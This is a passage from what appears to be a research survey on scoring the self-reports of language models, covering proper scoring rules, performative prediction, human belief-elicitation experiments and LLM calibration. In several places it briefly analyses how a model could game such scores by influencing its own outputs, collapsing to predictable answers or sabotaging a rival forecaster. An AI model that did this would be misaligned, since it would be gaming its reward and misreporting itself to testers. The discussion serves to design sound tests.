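A different proper rule can shrink the error when there are two outcomes. For a rule with curve $H$, the expected loss is the height of the tangent at $p$, read off at $f(p)$, which is $H(p)+H'(p)\,(f(p)-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{H'(p)}{H''(p)}.$$

The error is therefore small if the curve bends sharply relative to its slope. For the exponential curve $H(p)=-e^{Kp}$, the ratio $H'/H''$ is $1/K$ everywhere, so a large enough $K$ makes the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules to prove that near-honest reports are achievable with two outcomes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit.

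Such rules are hardly practical. If $\alpha=0.5$, keeping the error to one percentage point requires $K=50$. A small misreport near 2/3 is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2, so a model trained on the rule would learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

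With three outcomes, even the impractical solution no longer works. Every scoring curve over three outcomes has contour lines along which all honest reports earn the same score. The proof uses a world that becomes more predictable as the report moves along a contour, so the forecaster gains by misreporting in that direction. No choice of rule prevents this. The error shown to be unavoidable is small, about 1.3% of $L_f$ when $L_f$ is small. Still, lists of candidate outputs usually have more than two items, so a tester can't rely on the choice of scoring rule to ensure honest reports.

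*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers audits that can fine a forecaster for misreporting. The expected fine grows with the gap between the report and the probability that would have held without the forecaster's influence. In the example with $\alpha=0.25$, an expected fine of 4.5 times the squared gap would lower the best report from 0.80 to 0.71. No finite multiple would lower it to 0.70, because the gain from a small exaggeration is roughly proportional to the gap, while the fine is proportional to the gap squared.

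Chan proposes giving the forecaster a constant score and keeping the audit. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the outcome and can only lose by misreporting. Chan notes that it is unclear how an audit could penalize an algorithm, and that the scheme assumes the auditor can recognize a misreport. An auditor can do this much more easily with a language model than with an economist, because the auditor can rerun the prompt.

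### Conditional forecasts

Some forecasting problems have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylized epidemic in which any forecast that puts the chance of a large outbreak above 50% triggers social distancing that prevents it, and any lower forecast lets it happen, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making a separate forecast for each policy, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts hold however people respond, because the forecast affects infections only through the policy.

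Ordinary proper rules can still reward dishonest conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm. In business terms, a manager will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster sees the manager choose the first project and expects a binary Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely rates the first project at 20% sees the manager choose the second, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected loss is about 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that no nontrivial scoring rule of the usual kind can be proper across a broad class of such situations.

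In a test of self-reports, the prompt corresponds to the policy. A statement about how often a model says "oak" when a fresh conversation contains only "Name a tree" is a forecast conditional on that prompt. A tester who read the self-reports before choosing which prompts to run would be in the manager's position and might pick the prompts with the most predictable answers, so it is safer to fix the prompts in advance.

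One solution from Boeken and colleagues is to score the divergence alone. The principal collects several outcomes under the same forecast and estimates the divergence from them. For the Brier rule with two outcomes, their estimate uses the same finite-sample correction as the estimate for repeated runs of a prompt. Two observations per condition are enough to make the method proper. More would reduce the noise in the estimate, but noise doesn't change the forecaster's expected score.

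### Applying the remedies to a language model

The tester should freeze the model's weights, so that no score can change later outputs, and collect the answers in separate contexts that never contain the report. The output frequencies are then the same whatever the model reports. This is the $\alpha=0$ case in the table, where an honest report scores best. If the answers came from the same conversation as the report, the test would partly measure how well the model follows its own report.

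These precautions don't undo what happened before the test. Hudson lists several ways in which performative behavior could arise even if nobody deliberately trains for it. A model might learn to search for predictions with good expected scores, for example, or selection among models might favor those that influence outcomes. Selection can also reward collapse when every candidate is frozen, because a developer who picks the model with the lowest raw Brier loss will tend to pick one with little variety. Scoring the divergence alone prevents this:

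| Output frequencies | Stated weights | Raw Brier loss | Brier divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A collapsed model that describes itself badly (the last row) has a lower raw loss than a varied model that describes itself perfectly (the first row), but it ranks last by divergence.

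The divergence needs the finite-sample correction here, because without it the score would again partly reward collapse. With eight runs, the uncorrected estimate adds about 0.06 to the 50/50 model's score and nothing to the collapsed model's.

Even with the correction, the divergence does not penalize collapse. A model that always answers mango, and reports a weight of 100% for it, gets a perfect score. Collapse may still be the easiest solution for a model trained on the divergence, because a single certain answer is easier to describe than forty possible ones. Anyone who wants varied answers has to measure variety separately.

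Hudson proposes another way to cancel the entropy, by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the others' average score. They all forecast the same outcome, so a forecaster that makes it more predictable helps the others equally and gains nothing. For self-reports, though, a model that controlled its outputs could gain by producing answers that a weak rival forecasts badly. It is safer to compare the model with the measured frequencies, which gives the divergence again.

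### Can an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

Philosophers have an older objection to self-prediction, which would apply even without a score. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to have "subjective probabilities for things which are under his control". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) defends a similar view with an argument about betting.

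Suppose an agent prefers option $a$ to option $b$, and someone offers a bet that pays 1 if the agent chooses $a$. The agent can take the bet and then choose $a$, so any price up to 1 is acceptable. If fair betting rates measure belief, the agent must already be certain of choosing $a$. But then $b$ is not a real possibility, and there is nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are deliberating about, at least not the kind that guide bets. The betting rate goes to 1 because the agent controls the event being bet on, which is also why the raw Brier score rewards collapse.

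When the agent ranks several options equally, Levi's argument shows only that the agent must be certain of choosing one of them. It doesn't determine how the agent should divide probability among them. Requests such as "name a fruit" seem to involve ties like this.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that an agent's willingness to bet on $a$ while also doing $a$ does not reveal what the agent would pay for the bet alone. An agent who doubts they will go through with $a$ might refuse the bet on its own. Levi replied that such an agent doesn't fully control the choice, so the case falls outside the argument. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes James Joyce's answer that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but that preventing it doesn't require banning probabilities for one's own acts. It is enough to keep the probability of an act out of the calculation of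 that act's expected value.

Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* goes further and argues that such probabilities are ordinary. A diner who is still choosing a wine can judge that red wine is more likely than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Hájek also argues that Levi's ban would spread too far. If I believe my twin will choose as I do, or that I will choose the same way next Tuesday, the ban would also prevent me from having a probability for those choices.

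Part of the dispute may be about words, since Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi agree on more than their terms suggest. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) holds that a decision is itself a view of the future, which the agent reaches from reasons for acting and need not base on evidence about what is likely. On that account, "I will have the red" can be a decision even though it is worded as a forecast.

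A frozen model can still report on its other runs. Levi accepts that people may assign probabilities to their own acts when they are not deliberating and lack control over what they will do. A model that writes a list of weights doesn't control separate runs that never receive the list. Those runs resemble Hájek's twin, but the model isn't choosing a fruit while it reports how often it names each one, so its report can be an ordinary forecast. The objection has more force if the model must state the weights and then choose an answer in the same conversation.

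More speculatively, an agent that knew the other runs were copies of itself might treat its own inclinations as evidence about theirs, and decide to be predictable in the hope that the copies would do the same. This would raise the score only if the copies reasoned the same way, even though their prompt just asks for a fruit and doesn't mention a score.

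## What experiments on people show about scored probability reports

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the reporter cares solely about the average score. People paid for their reports usually care about risk too, and economists have spent decades studying how payments affect the answers.

### Why risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%

Suppose an experimenter pays for a probability report $r$ using the quadratic rule, which turns the Brier score into a payment of up to $10. The reporter receives $10\,(1-(1-r)^2)$ dollars if the event happens and $10\,(1-r^2)$ dollars if it doesn't.

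Someone who believes the event has an 80% chance and reports 80% gets $9.60 if it happens and $3.60 if it doesn't. Reporting 74% changes these amounts to $9.32 and $4.52. Many people would accept the drop in expected payment, from $8.40 to about $8.36, to narrow the gap between the good and bad results from $6.00 to $4.80.

The size of the distortion depends on how the value of an extra dollar changes as payments grow. Let $q$ be the belief, $u$ the usefulness of money to the reporter, and $x_1$ and $x_0$ the payments with and without the event. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives

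$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{u'(x_1)}{u'(x_0)}.$$

For a risk-neutral person an extra dollar is always worth the same, so the last fraction is 1 and the best report is honest. For a risk-averse person an extra dollar is worth less when the payment is already high. The fraction is then below 1 for beliefs above 50%, which shrinks the reported odds. With $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$, a common textbook example, the best reports are:

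| Belief | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 50% | 58% | 65% | 74% | 83% |

Small stakes can reduce the problem, as Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926, but not for everyone. For someone with square-root utility, the formula depends only on the ratio of the two payments, so a maximum of ten cents leads to the same reports as a maximum of ten dollars. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods, describes a proof by Armantier and Treich that lower stakes help only if people's relative risk aversion rises with the amount at stake. Armantier and Treich's own subjects showed that pattern, and their reports were less biased when payments were low. But very small payments also give people little reason to think about the question.

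### Correcting the reports, or changing the payment

One solution is to measure the distortion and undo it. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, first had people report on events with known probabilities, such as throws of two ten-sided dice. This gives a curve $R(p)$, the report a person makes when the true probability is $p$. The experimenter can then read the curve backwards. If someone reports 74% for an event that the dice make 80% likely, a later report of 74% about something else probably reflects a belief of 80%. (The instructions that Offerman and colleagues gave to subjects use the example of whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.)

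This correction assumes nothing about the shape of people's utility functions, and it works even for people who overweight or underweight some probabilities when they choose between bets. However, it requires many extra questions, and it fails where the curve is flat. Many subjects reported exactly 50% for a range of intermediate probabilities, so a report of 50% could not be traced back to a single belief. The method also assumes that people treat dice and history questions alike. A tester who used a language model's errors on dice probabilities to correct its self-reports would rely on a similarly uncertain assumption.

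The other solution is to change the currency. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, offer a fixed prize and let the report determine the chance of winning it. The experimenter computes the squared error, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and pays the prize if the error is below the number. The chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the squared error. There are only two possible results, so expected utility rises in a straight line with the chance of winning, and anyone who prefers the prize to no prize should report honestly. (The idea of paying in lottery tickets goes back at least to Cedric Smith in 1961.)

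Hossain and Okui compared the binarized rule with the quadratic rule in an experiment on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the color composition of an urn with 100 balls and reported the probability of drawing a particular color. After ten unpaid practice rounds, each student played one paid round under each rule. The average squared error, in percentage points, was 170 under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule (typical errors of about 13 and 10 points). When the true probability rose by 10 points, reports rose by 8.4 points under the quadratic rule and 9.2 under the binarized rule. More risk-averse students gave more compressed reports under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule, as the theory predicts. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and errors were sizable under both rules even though the task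 required little more than counting balls.

### Explaining the incentives can make reports worse

Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and reports 80% under the binarized rule wins with probability 96% if it happens and 36% if it doesn't. Reporting 70% changes these probabilities to 91% and 51%. The overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, but a person who looks at the two outcomes separately sees a loss of 5 percentage points and a gain of 15.

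Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people fall for this. Their undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 per version of the experiment, read the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one would be selected, such as 3 in 10. They then reported that chance for a possible $8 prize. An honest participant only had to repeat the number. Everyone learned that the most accurate report gave the best chance of winning, and the versions differed in what else people learned about the payments:

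| Information about the payments | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact winning chances on screen | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The version with the most transparent incentives produced nearly twice as many false reports as the version with no details. When the exact chances were on screen, false reports moved towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme. This pattern disappeared when the chances were not shown. In another version, people received no details at the start but saw their winning chances after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues found no link between these errors and individual risk aversion, so risk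 aversion alone may not explain the shift towards 50% in earlier experiments.

A bias like this can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimate their chance of winning a tournament. When participants weren't given payment details, men put their chance of winning about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed similarly. With the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

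*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the center. Newer data support the finding less. Healy's 2026 lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, describe an experiment with John Kagel in which pairs of people had to agree on a report and could discuss it by chat. Of roughly 60 pairs under the binarized rule, only one or two discussed reporting something other than what they believed. An online rerun of the Pittsburgh comparison, with about 100 American adults per version, did not reproduce its result.

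Healy also tried the linear rule, under which anyone who thinks an event is more than 50% likely should report 100%. In preliminary data from just over 30 people, only one mentioned this in the chat, and their partner dismissed it. Healy's subjects typed their answers, while the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider with the winning chances shown beneath it, which may have drawn more attention to the payments. The size of the effect probably depends on such details. A tester who describes a scoring rule in a language model's prompt should therefore also run the prompt without the description, because the description might change the stated weights without making them more accurate.

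### When it is enough to ask

Experiments comparing paid and unpaid probability reports have had conflicting results. Schlag and colleagues cite one in which reports paid under the quadratic rule were closer to the actual frequencies than unpaid reports were, and another with the opposite result. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a newer comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who found that incentives don't always produce better data online, despite their theoretical advantages.

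Schlag and colleagues recommend asking questions without incentives when people are fresh, the task is straightforward and nobody has an obvious reason to misreport. They recommend incentives for tedious or complex tasks, where people might click through, and for research where careless answers could be mistaken for a bias. For example, psychologists had found that people overestimate how many others share their views, but Engelmann and Strobel could not reproduce this when they paid for accuracy and gave subjects representative information. Incentives are also useful when people may want to justify themselves. Someone who has just kept all the money in a sharing game might claim to have expected the same from everyone else.

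Paying people for accurate reports can distort those reports if they already have a stake in the event. A player who will earn money if a partner cooperates can insure against the partner not cooperating by understating the chance of cooperation. Blanco and colleagues found that a sizable number of people did this in a simple coordination game, where the opportunity was obvious, but not in a more complicated game.

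In all these comparisons, nobody can observe a person's true belief. Experimenters either tell people the probability, which makes the task nearly trivial, or compare reports with what happens, in which case they can't tell dishonest reports from honest mistakes. Someone testing a language model's self-reports avoids this difficulty by rerunning the prompt to estimate how often the model gives each answer.

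### Overconfidence

Honest reports can still be badly wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the research up to 1980 and found widespread overconfidence, especially on hard questions. In one experiment, people looked at children's drawings and judged whether each came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68%. The gap narrows as questions get easier, and people are often underconfident on tests where they answer more than about 80% of the questions correctly.

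People do even worse with ranges. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have a 98% chance of containing some unknown quantity. The truth fell outside roughly 40% of the ranges, when it should have fallen outside about 2%. After feedback, the figure was still around 20%.

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' rain probabilities were well calibrated. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right, which most people in the other experiments never did.

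Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because quiz writers tend to pick ones with surprising answers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave people a typical set of general-knowledge questions, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 14 percentage points. When they asked which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger, the gap almost disappeared.

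When the same people estimated how many questions in a set they had answered correctly, their estimates were close to the true number or below it. So a person can be overconfident about single answers and still judge a frequency quite well. A language model's self-reports are also statements about frequencies, so they could be well calibrated even if its confidence in its answers is not.

Random noise can also make people look overconfident, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994. If people's reports fluctuate around well-calibrated beliefs, the reports of 95% will include many that fluctuated upwards, so the events they describe will happen less than 95% of the time. A model's stated weights also vary between runs of the same list prompt, and its highest weights could look too high for this reason alone. Averaging the weights over several lists would reduce the effect.

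### Weighting experts by their record

Governments and engineers often need probabilities for events with little data, such as a dam failure or a volcanic eruption, so they ask several experts, who disagree. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) proposes weighting the experts by how well they do on *seed questions*, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke called this method the classical model.

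For each quantity, an expert states three values, which the truth should fall below with probability 5%, 50% and 95%. These values create four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. With $N$ seed questions, and a share $s_i$ of the true answers in interval $i$, the analyst computes

$$2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

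where $p_i$ are the ideal proportions. The sum is the logarithmic divergence between what happened and what should have happened. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, which the analyst approximates with a standard chi-squared table.

Two invented experts each give ranges for ten seed questions. For the first expert, five correct answers fall on each side of the middle value, and none fall outside the outer values. This expert's calibration score is 0.55. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so three correct answers fall below them, three fall above, and two fall in each of the middle intervals. This expert scores 0.0018, about 300 times lower.

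Calibration alone would reward experts who give ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Informativeness usually varies between experts by a factor of about three, so it mainly distinguishes between well-calibrated experts. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The cutoff removes many experts. In 33 professional studies with 320 experts, Colson and Cooke found that about seven in ten had calibration scores below 0.05. It is less certain whether the weights improve predictions. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that their advantage over a simple average was doubtful on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the weights on such questions in the 33 later studies and found that the weighted combination beat the simple average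 in most of them.

The method depends on seed questions that resemble the questions of interest. These can be hard to find for something like a volcanic eruption, but for self-reports a tester can make one from any prompt by running it 200 times.

### How the list of categories shapes the answer

Cooke's experts choose their own values, but many surveys supply a list of categories and ask for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, show that the answers depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. They suggest that people start by giving each of $k$ categories a probability of $1/k$ and then don't adjust far enough. A simple version of this idea is

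$$\text{report}=\frac{\lambda}{k}+(1-\lambda)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the probability the person would otherwise give and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, an event with $q=0.7$ gets a report of 0.64 when the list has two categories and 0.55 when it has five, although nothing about the event has changed.

The wording of a question can suggest how to divide up the possibilities even when it doesn't list them. Fox and Rottenstreich asked one group how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and another group how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. The first group's probabilities were about twice as high.

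Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis. With only two categories, it pulls reports towards 50%, just as risk aversion does, so a yes-or-no experiment may not distinguish the two.

People also assign too little probability to causes that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without several of the main causes. Based on the first group's answers, this group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Most of the probability of the missing causes went to the causes still shown.

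If models behave the same way in verbalized sampling, a list of five coffee jokes would understate the chance of any joke it leaves out, and the weights of the listed jokes would depend on how many jokes the user requested. A tester can check this by requesting lists of different lengths and comparing the weights of the items that appear in all of them.

### Predicting one's own choices

The closest human parallel to a model's self-report is a statement such as "there is a 30% chance that I will buy a car". Market researchers used to ask only whether people intended to buy. In 1990, Charles Manski showed that such answers reveal little about how many people will buy, even under ideal conditions. Suppose everyone who thinks a purchase more likely than not says yes, everyone else says no, and their beliefs are right on average. Those who say yes then have a 50% to 100% chance of buying, and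 the rest have a 0% to 50% chance. If 20% say yes, the share who will buy could be from 10% to 60%.

Thomas Juster's *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966) had already described a survey that asked American households for their chances of buying, on an eleven-point scale from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". Follow-up interviews recorded what the households bought. The stated chances explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as yes-or-no intentions did. Much of the gain came from households without a plan to buy. They account for many purchases because there are so many of them, and the scale could separate those with a small chance of buying from those with none.

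Delavande and Manski found a similar benefit in voting. Before the 2008 presidential election, they repeatedly asked members of an American survey panel for the percent chance that they would vote, and for whom. Throughout, combining these percentages with answers to ordinary verbal questions gave better predictions of what people later said they had done than using either alone. The percentages were the better predictor in early August, and the verbal answers were better in late October.

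People do worse when one of the options is admirable. In an experiment by Epley and Dunning (2000), 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil for charity, and 43% did. They expected 56% of their peers to buy one, which was closer to the truth. The students seem to have based predictions about themselves on their good intentions, and predictions about others on experience of how people usually behave.

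Predicting a choice can also change it. Steven Sherman (1980) had people predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and 48% said they would. When someone later called to ask them, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of a group that had made no prediction. The predictions far overstated how often people would ordinarily agree, but making them moved the actual rate closer to the predicted one. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found a smaller effect on car sales. Of the households that had answered a question about their plans to buy a car, 3.3% bought one within six months, compared with 2.4% of the others. These experiments support the precaution of keeping a model's stated weights out of the conversations used to measure its output frequencies.

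When a person reports a 30% chance of making a choice, the uncertainty has a different source than when a model does. Manski (1999) points out that a survey question never fully describes the situation in which someone will choose. People asked whether they will buy a car, for example, don't know whether their old one will break down or what a new one will cost, and a probability lets them express that uncertainty. When a model answers a fixed prompt at fixed settings, no such details are missing, and its answers vary mainly because tokens are sampled at random.

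## What counts as a calibrated self-report, and how to test for one

Comparing stated weights with measured output frequencies is a fair test only if the weights are meant to describe those frequencies. Many requests for probabilities don't specify this, and much of the research on "calibration" in language models compares the stated probabilities with something other than output frequencies.

### Four things a weight can describe

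Suppose a model lists possible answers to the question "What color is a banana?" and puts 0.7 beside "yellow". The number could be accurate in four different senses:

| What the 0.7 describes | What would make it accurate |
|---|---|
| The model's own output frequency | "Yellow" makes up 70% of the model's fresh replies to the question |
| A target distribution | 70% of the bananas in some specified place are yellow |
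| Training-text frequency | "Yellow" makes up 70% of the color words that describe bananas in the training text |
| Correctness | Over many questions, answers with a weight of 0.7 are right 70% of the time |

These quantities can differ widely. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Text can also accurately record what people believe and still be a poor guide to the truth. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% believed that the Earth is flat. A weight of 0.10 on "flat" would match opinion in that survey but would be far too high as the probability that the Earth is flat.

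A prompt like "Name a fruit" has no correct answer, and it has no target distribution unless it supplies one. Without one, the model's self-assigned weights can be compared only with its own output frequencies or with frequencies in text. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes a check on verbalized sampling that used text frequencies, for questions about states, countries and programming languages, whose names are easy to count in a body of text.

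The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is to ask a question that can refer only to output frequency, such as "If 100 people each sent you this message in a new conversation, how many replies would name each fruit?" A question like "How likely is each answer?" could refer to any of the four quantities.

### Why confidence and output frequency should differ

Calibration about correctness is the kind most easily confused with calibration about output frequency, because people often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. But a model with sensible confidence and a model that answers well should produce different numbers on this test.

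Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the available evidence gives the better one a 70% chance of being correct. A model that always gives the better answer is right 70% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be correct is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Training for accuracy should therefore push the model to give the better answer 100% of the time, even though its confidence in that answer should stay at 70%. If the model then writes 0.7 beside the answer, that weight correctly states its confidence but is 0.3 too low as a self-report of how often it gives the answer.

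Wagner and Abend argue that how often a model gives an answer isn't supposed to match how often that answer is correct, although researchers often call a model overconfident when the first number is higher. In one of their examples, two models answer a question about when a man named Mark Bils was born. One states a date outright, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date every time, however doubtful it is. They conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model write it out.

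The argument assumes that training rewards individual answers for being right. The first stage of training instead scores a model's next-token probabilities with the logarithmic rule, which rewards matching the frequencies in the text. There is no particular reason to expect a *base model*, which has had only this stage, to favor its best guess.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found the pattern this would predict in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. When 70% of the samples agreed, for example, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time. Chat models were often overconfident.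 In one model family, a version trained only to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training to favor preferred answers over rejected ones made its calibration much worse.

Reasoning before answering also caused a mismatch between how often a model gave an answer and how likely that answer was to be correct, sometimes in the opposite direction. When a base model reasoned first on school mathematics problems, its most common answer was almost always correct, but often only slightly more common than the others. The answer's frequency therefore understated its chance of being correct.

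Nakkiran and colleagues think that a base model's output frequencies match correctness when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. To test this, they trained small add-ons to output that distribution directly from the question. Base models whose add-ons predicted the distribution well were also better calibrated. This suggests that a model can sometimes be easily trained to produce the information a self-report needs, although an ordinary chat model may not be able to report it when asked.

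### What stated confidence tracks

An early comparison found that the confidence chat models state can be closer to their accuracy than their output frequencies are. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five models of the time about 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. One measure of confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The others were numbers the model wrote down, either for one answer or for the best of four guesses. The table gives GPT-4's expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

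| Questions | Agreement among ten answers | Stated, one answer | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

The advantage did not always hold. On the science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence in a single answer had an error of 0.265, compared with 0.216 for agreement.

Newer work suggests models do better when they must spread probability over all the answers. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. GPT-4.1 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.263 when it stated confidence in one answer, 0.197 when it gave two guesses with probabilities, and 0.163 when it gave a full distribution. The small model Qwen3-4B improved from 0.426 to 0.247. A full distribution did not always help. For example, Qwen3-4B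 did worse with one on a set of olympiad problems.

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or agreement between samples better separates right answers from wrong ones. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is guessing). With eight samples per question in science subjects, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 78.3% and agreement 75.5%. Averaging the two measures gave 80.2% with only two samples. If both were noisy measurements of one quantity, eight samples of either should have done better than two samples of both, so they probably carry partly different information.

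*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared agreement and stated confidence in smaller Qwen2.5 models. On 842 matched questions, agreement had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) and twice the resolution. But stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), because after adjustment it mostly stayed close to the models' average accuracy, like a weather forecast that gives the local average every day.

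A model's stated confidence may track its willingness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence, then later saw its answer and chose either to commit to it or to say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 13 AUROC points on a scale with verbal labels. Confidence computed from token probabilities showed no reliable gap.

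Some of the variation in stated confidence is a difference in style between models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to work out which answer came from a teenager. Their average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, but the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for three others. Confidence was a better clue to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right.

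None of these results measures a self-report.

### Pooled calibration and per-prompt agreement

Even when everyone agrees that the weights describe output frequencies, there is a weak and a strong sense in which they can be right. Let $w_x(a)$ be the weight a model states for answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_x(a)$ the answer's output frequency. *Pooled calibration* requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_x(a)\mid w_x(a)=w\right]=w\quad\text{for every weight } w,$$

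so that outputs with a weight of 0.2 occur in 20% of runs on average, across all the prompts in the test. *Per-prompt agreement* requires that

$$w_x(a)=\pi_x(a)\quad\text{for every prompt and answer.}$$

If a model's self-assigned weights match its output frequencies on every prompt, they are also calibrated when pooled across prompts, but pooled calibration doesn't guarantee a match on each prompt. In the earlier example, the model gives a weight of 0.5 on two prompts whose output frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. The pooled frequency is 0.5, which matches the weight, even though the weight is off by 0.4 on each prompt.

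Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this hidden error, which statisticians call the *grouping loss*. Any strictly proper score splits as

$$\text{expected score}=\text{calibration loss}+\text{grouping loss}+\text{irreducible loss}.$$

For the two prompts, the binary Brier score of 0.25 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.4² = 0.16, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the randomness of the outputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a medical example in which a classifier assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could still contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models, whose confidence can look right overall but be far off for certain types of question.

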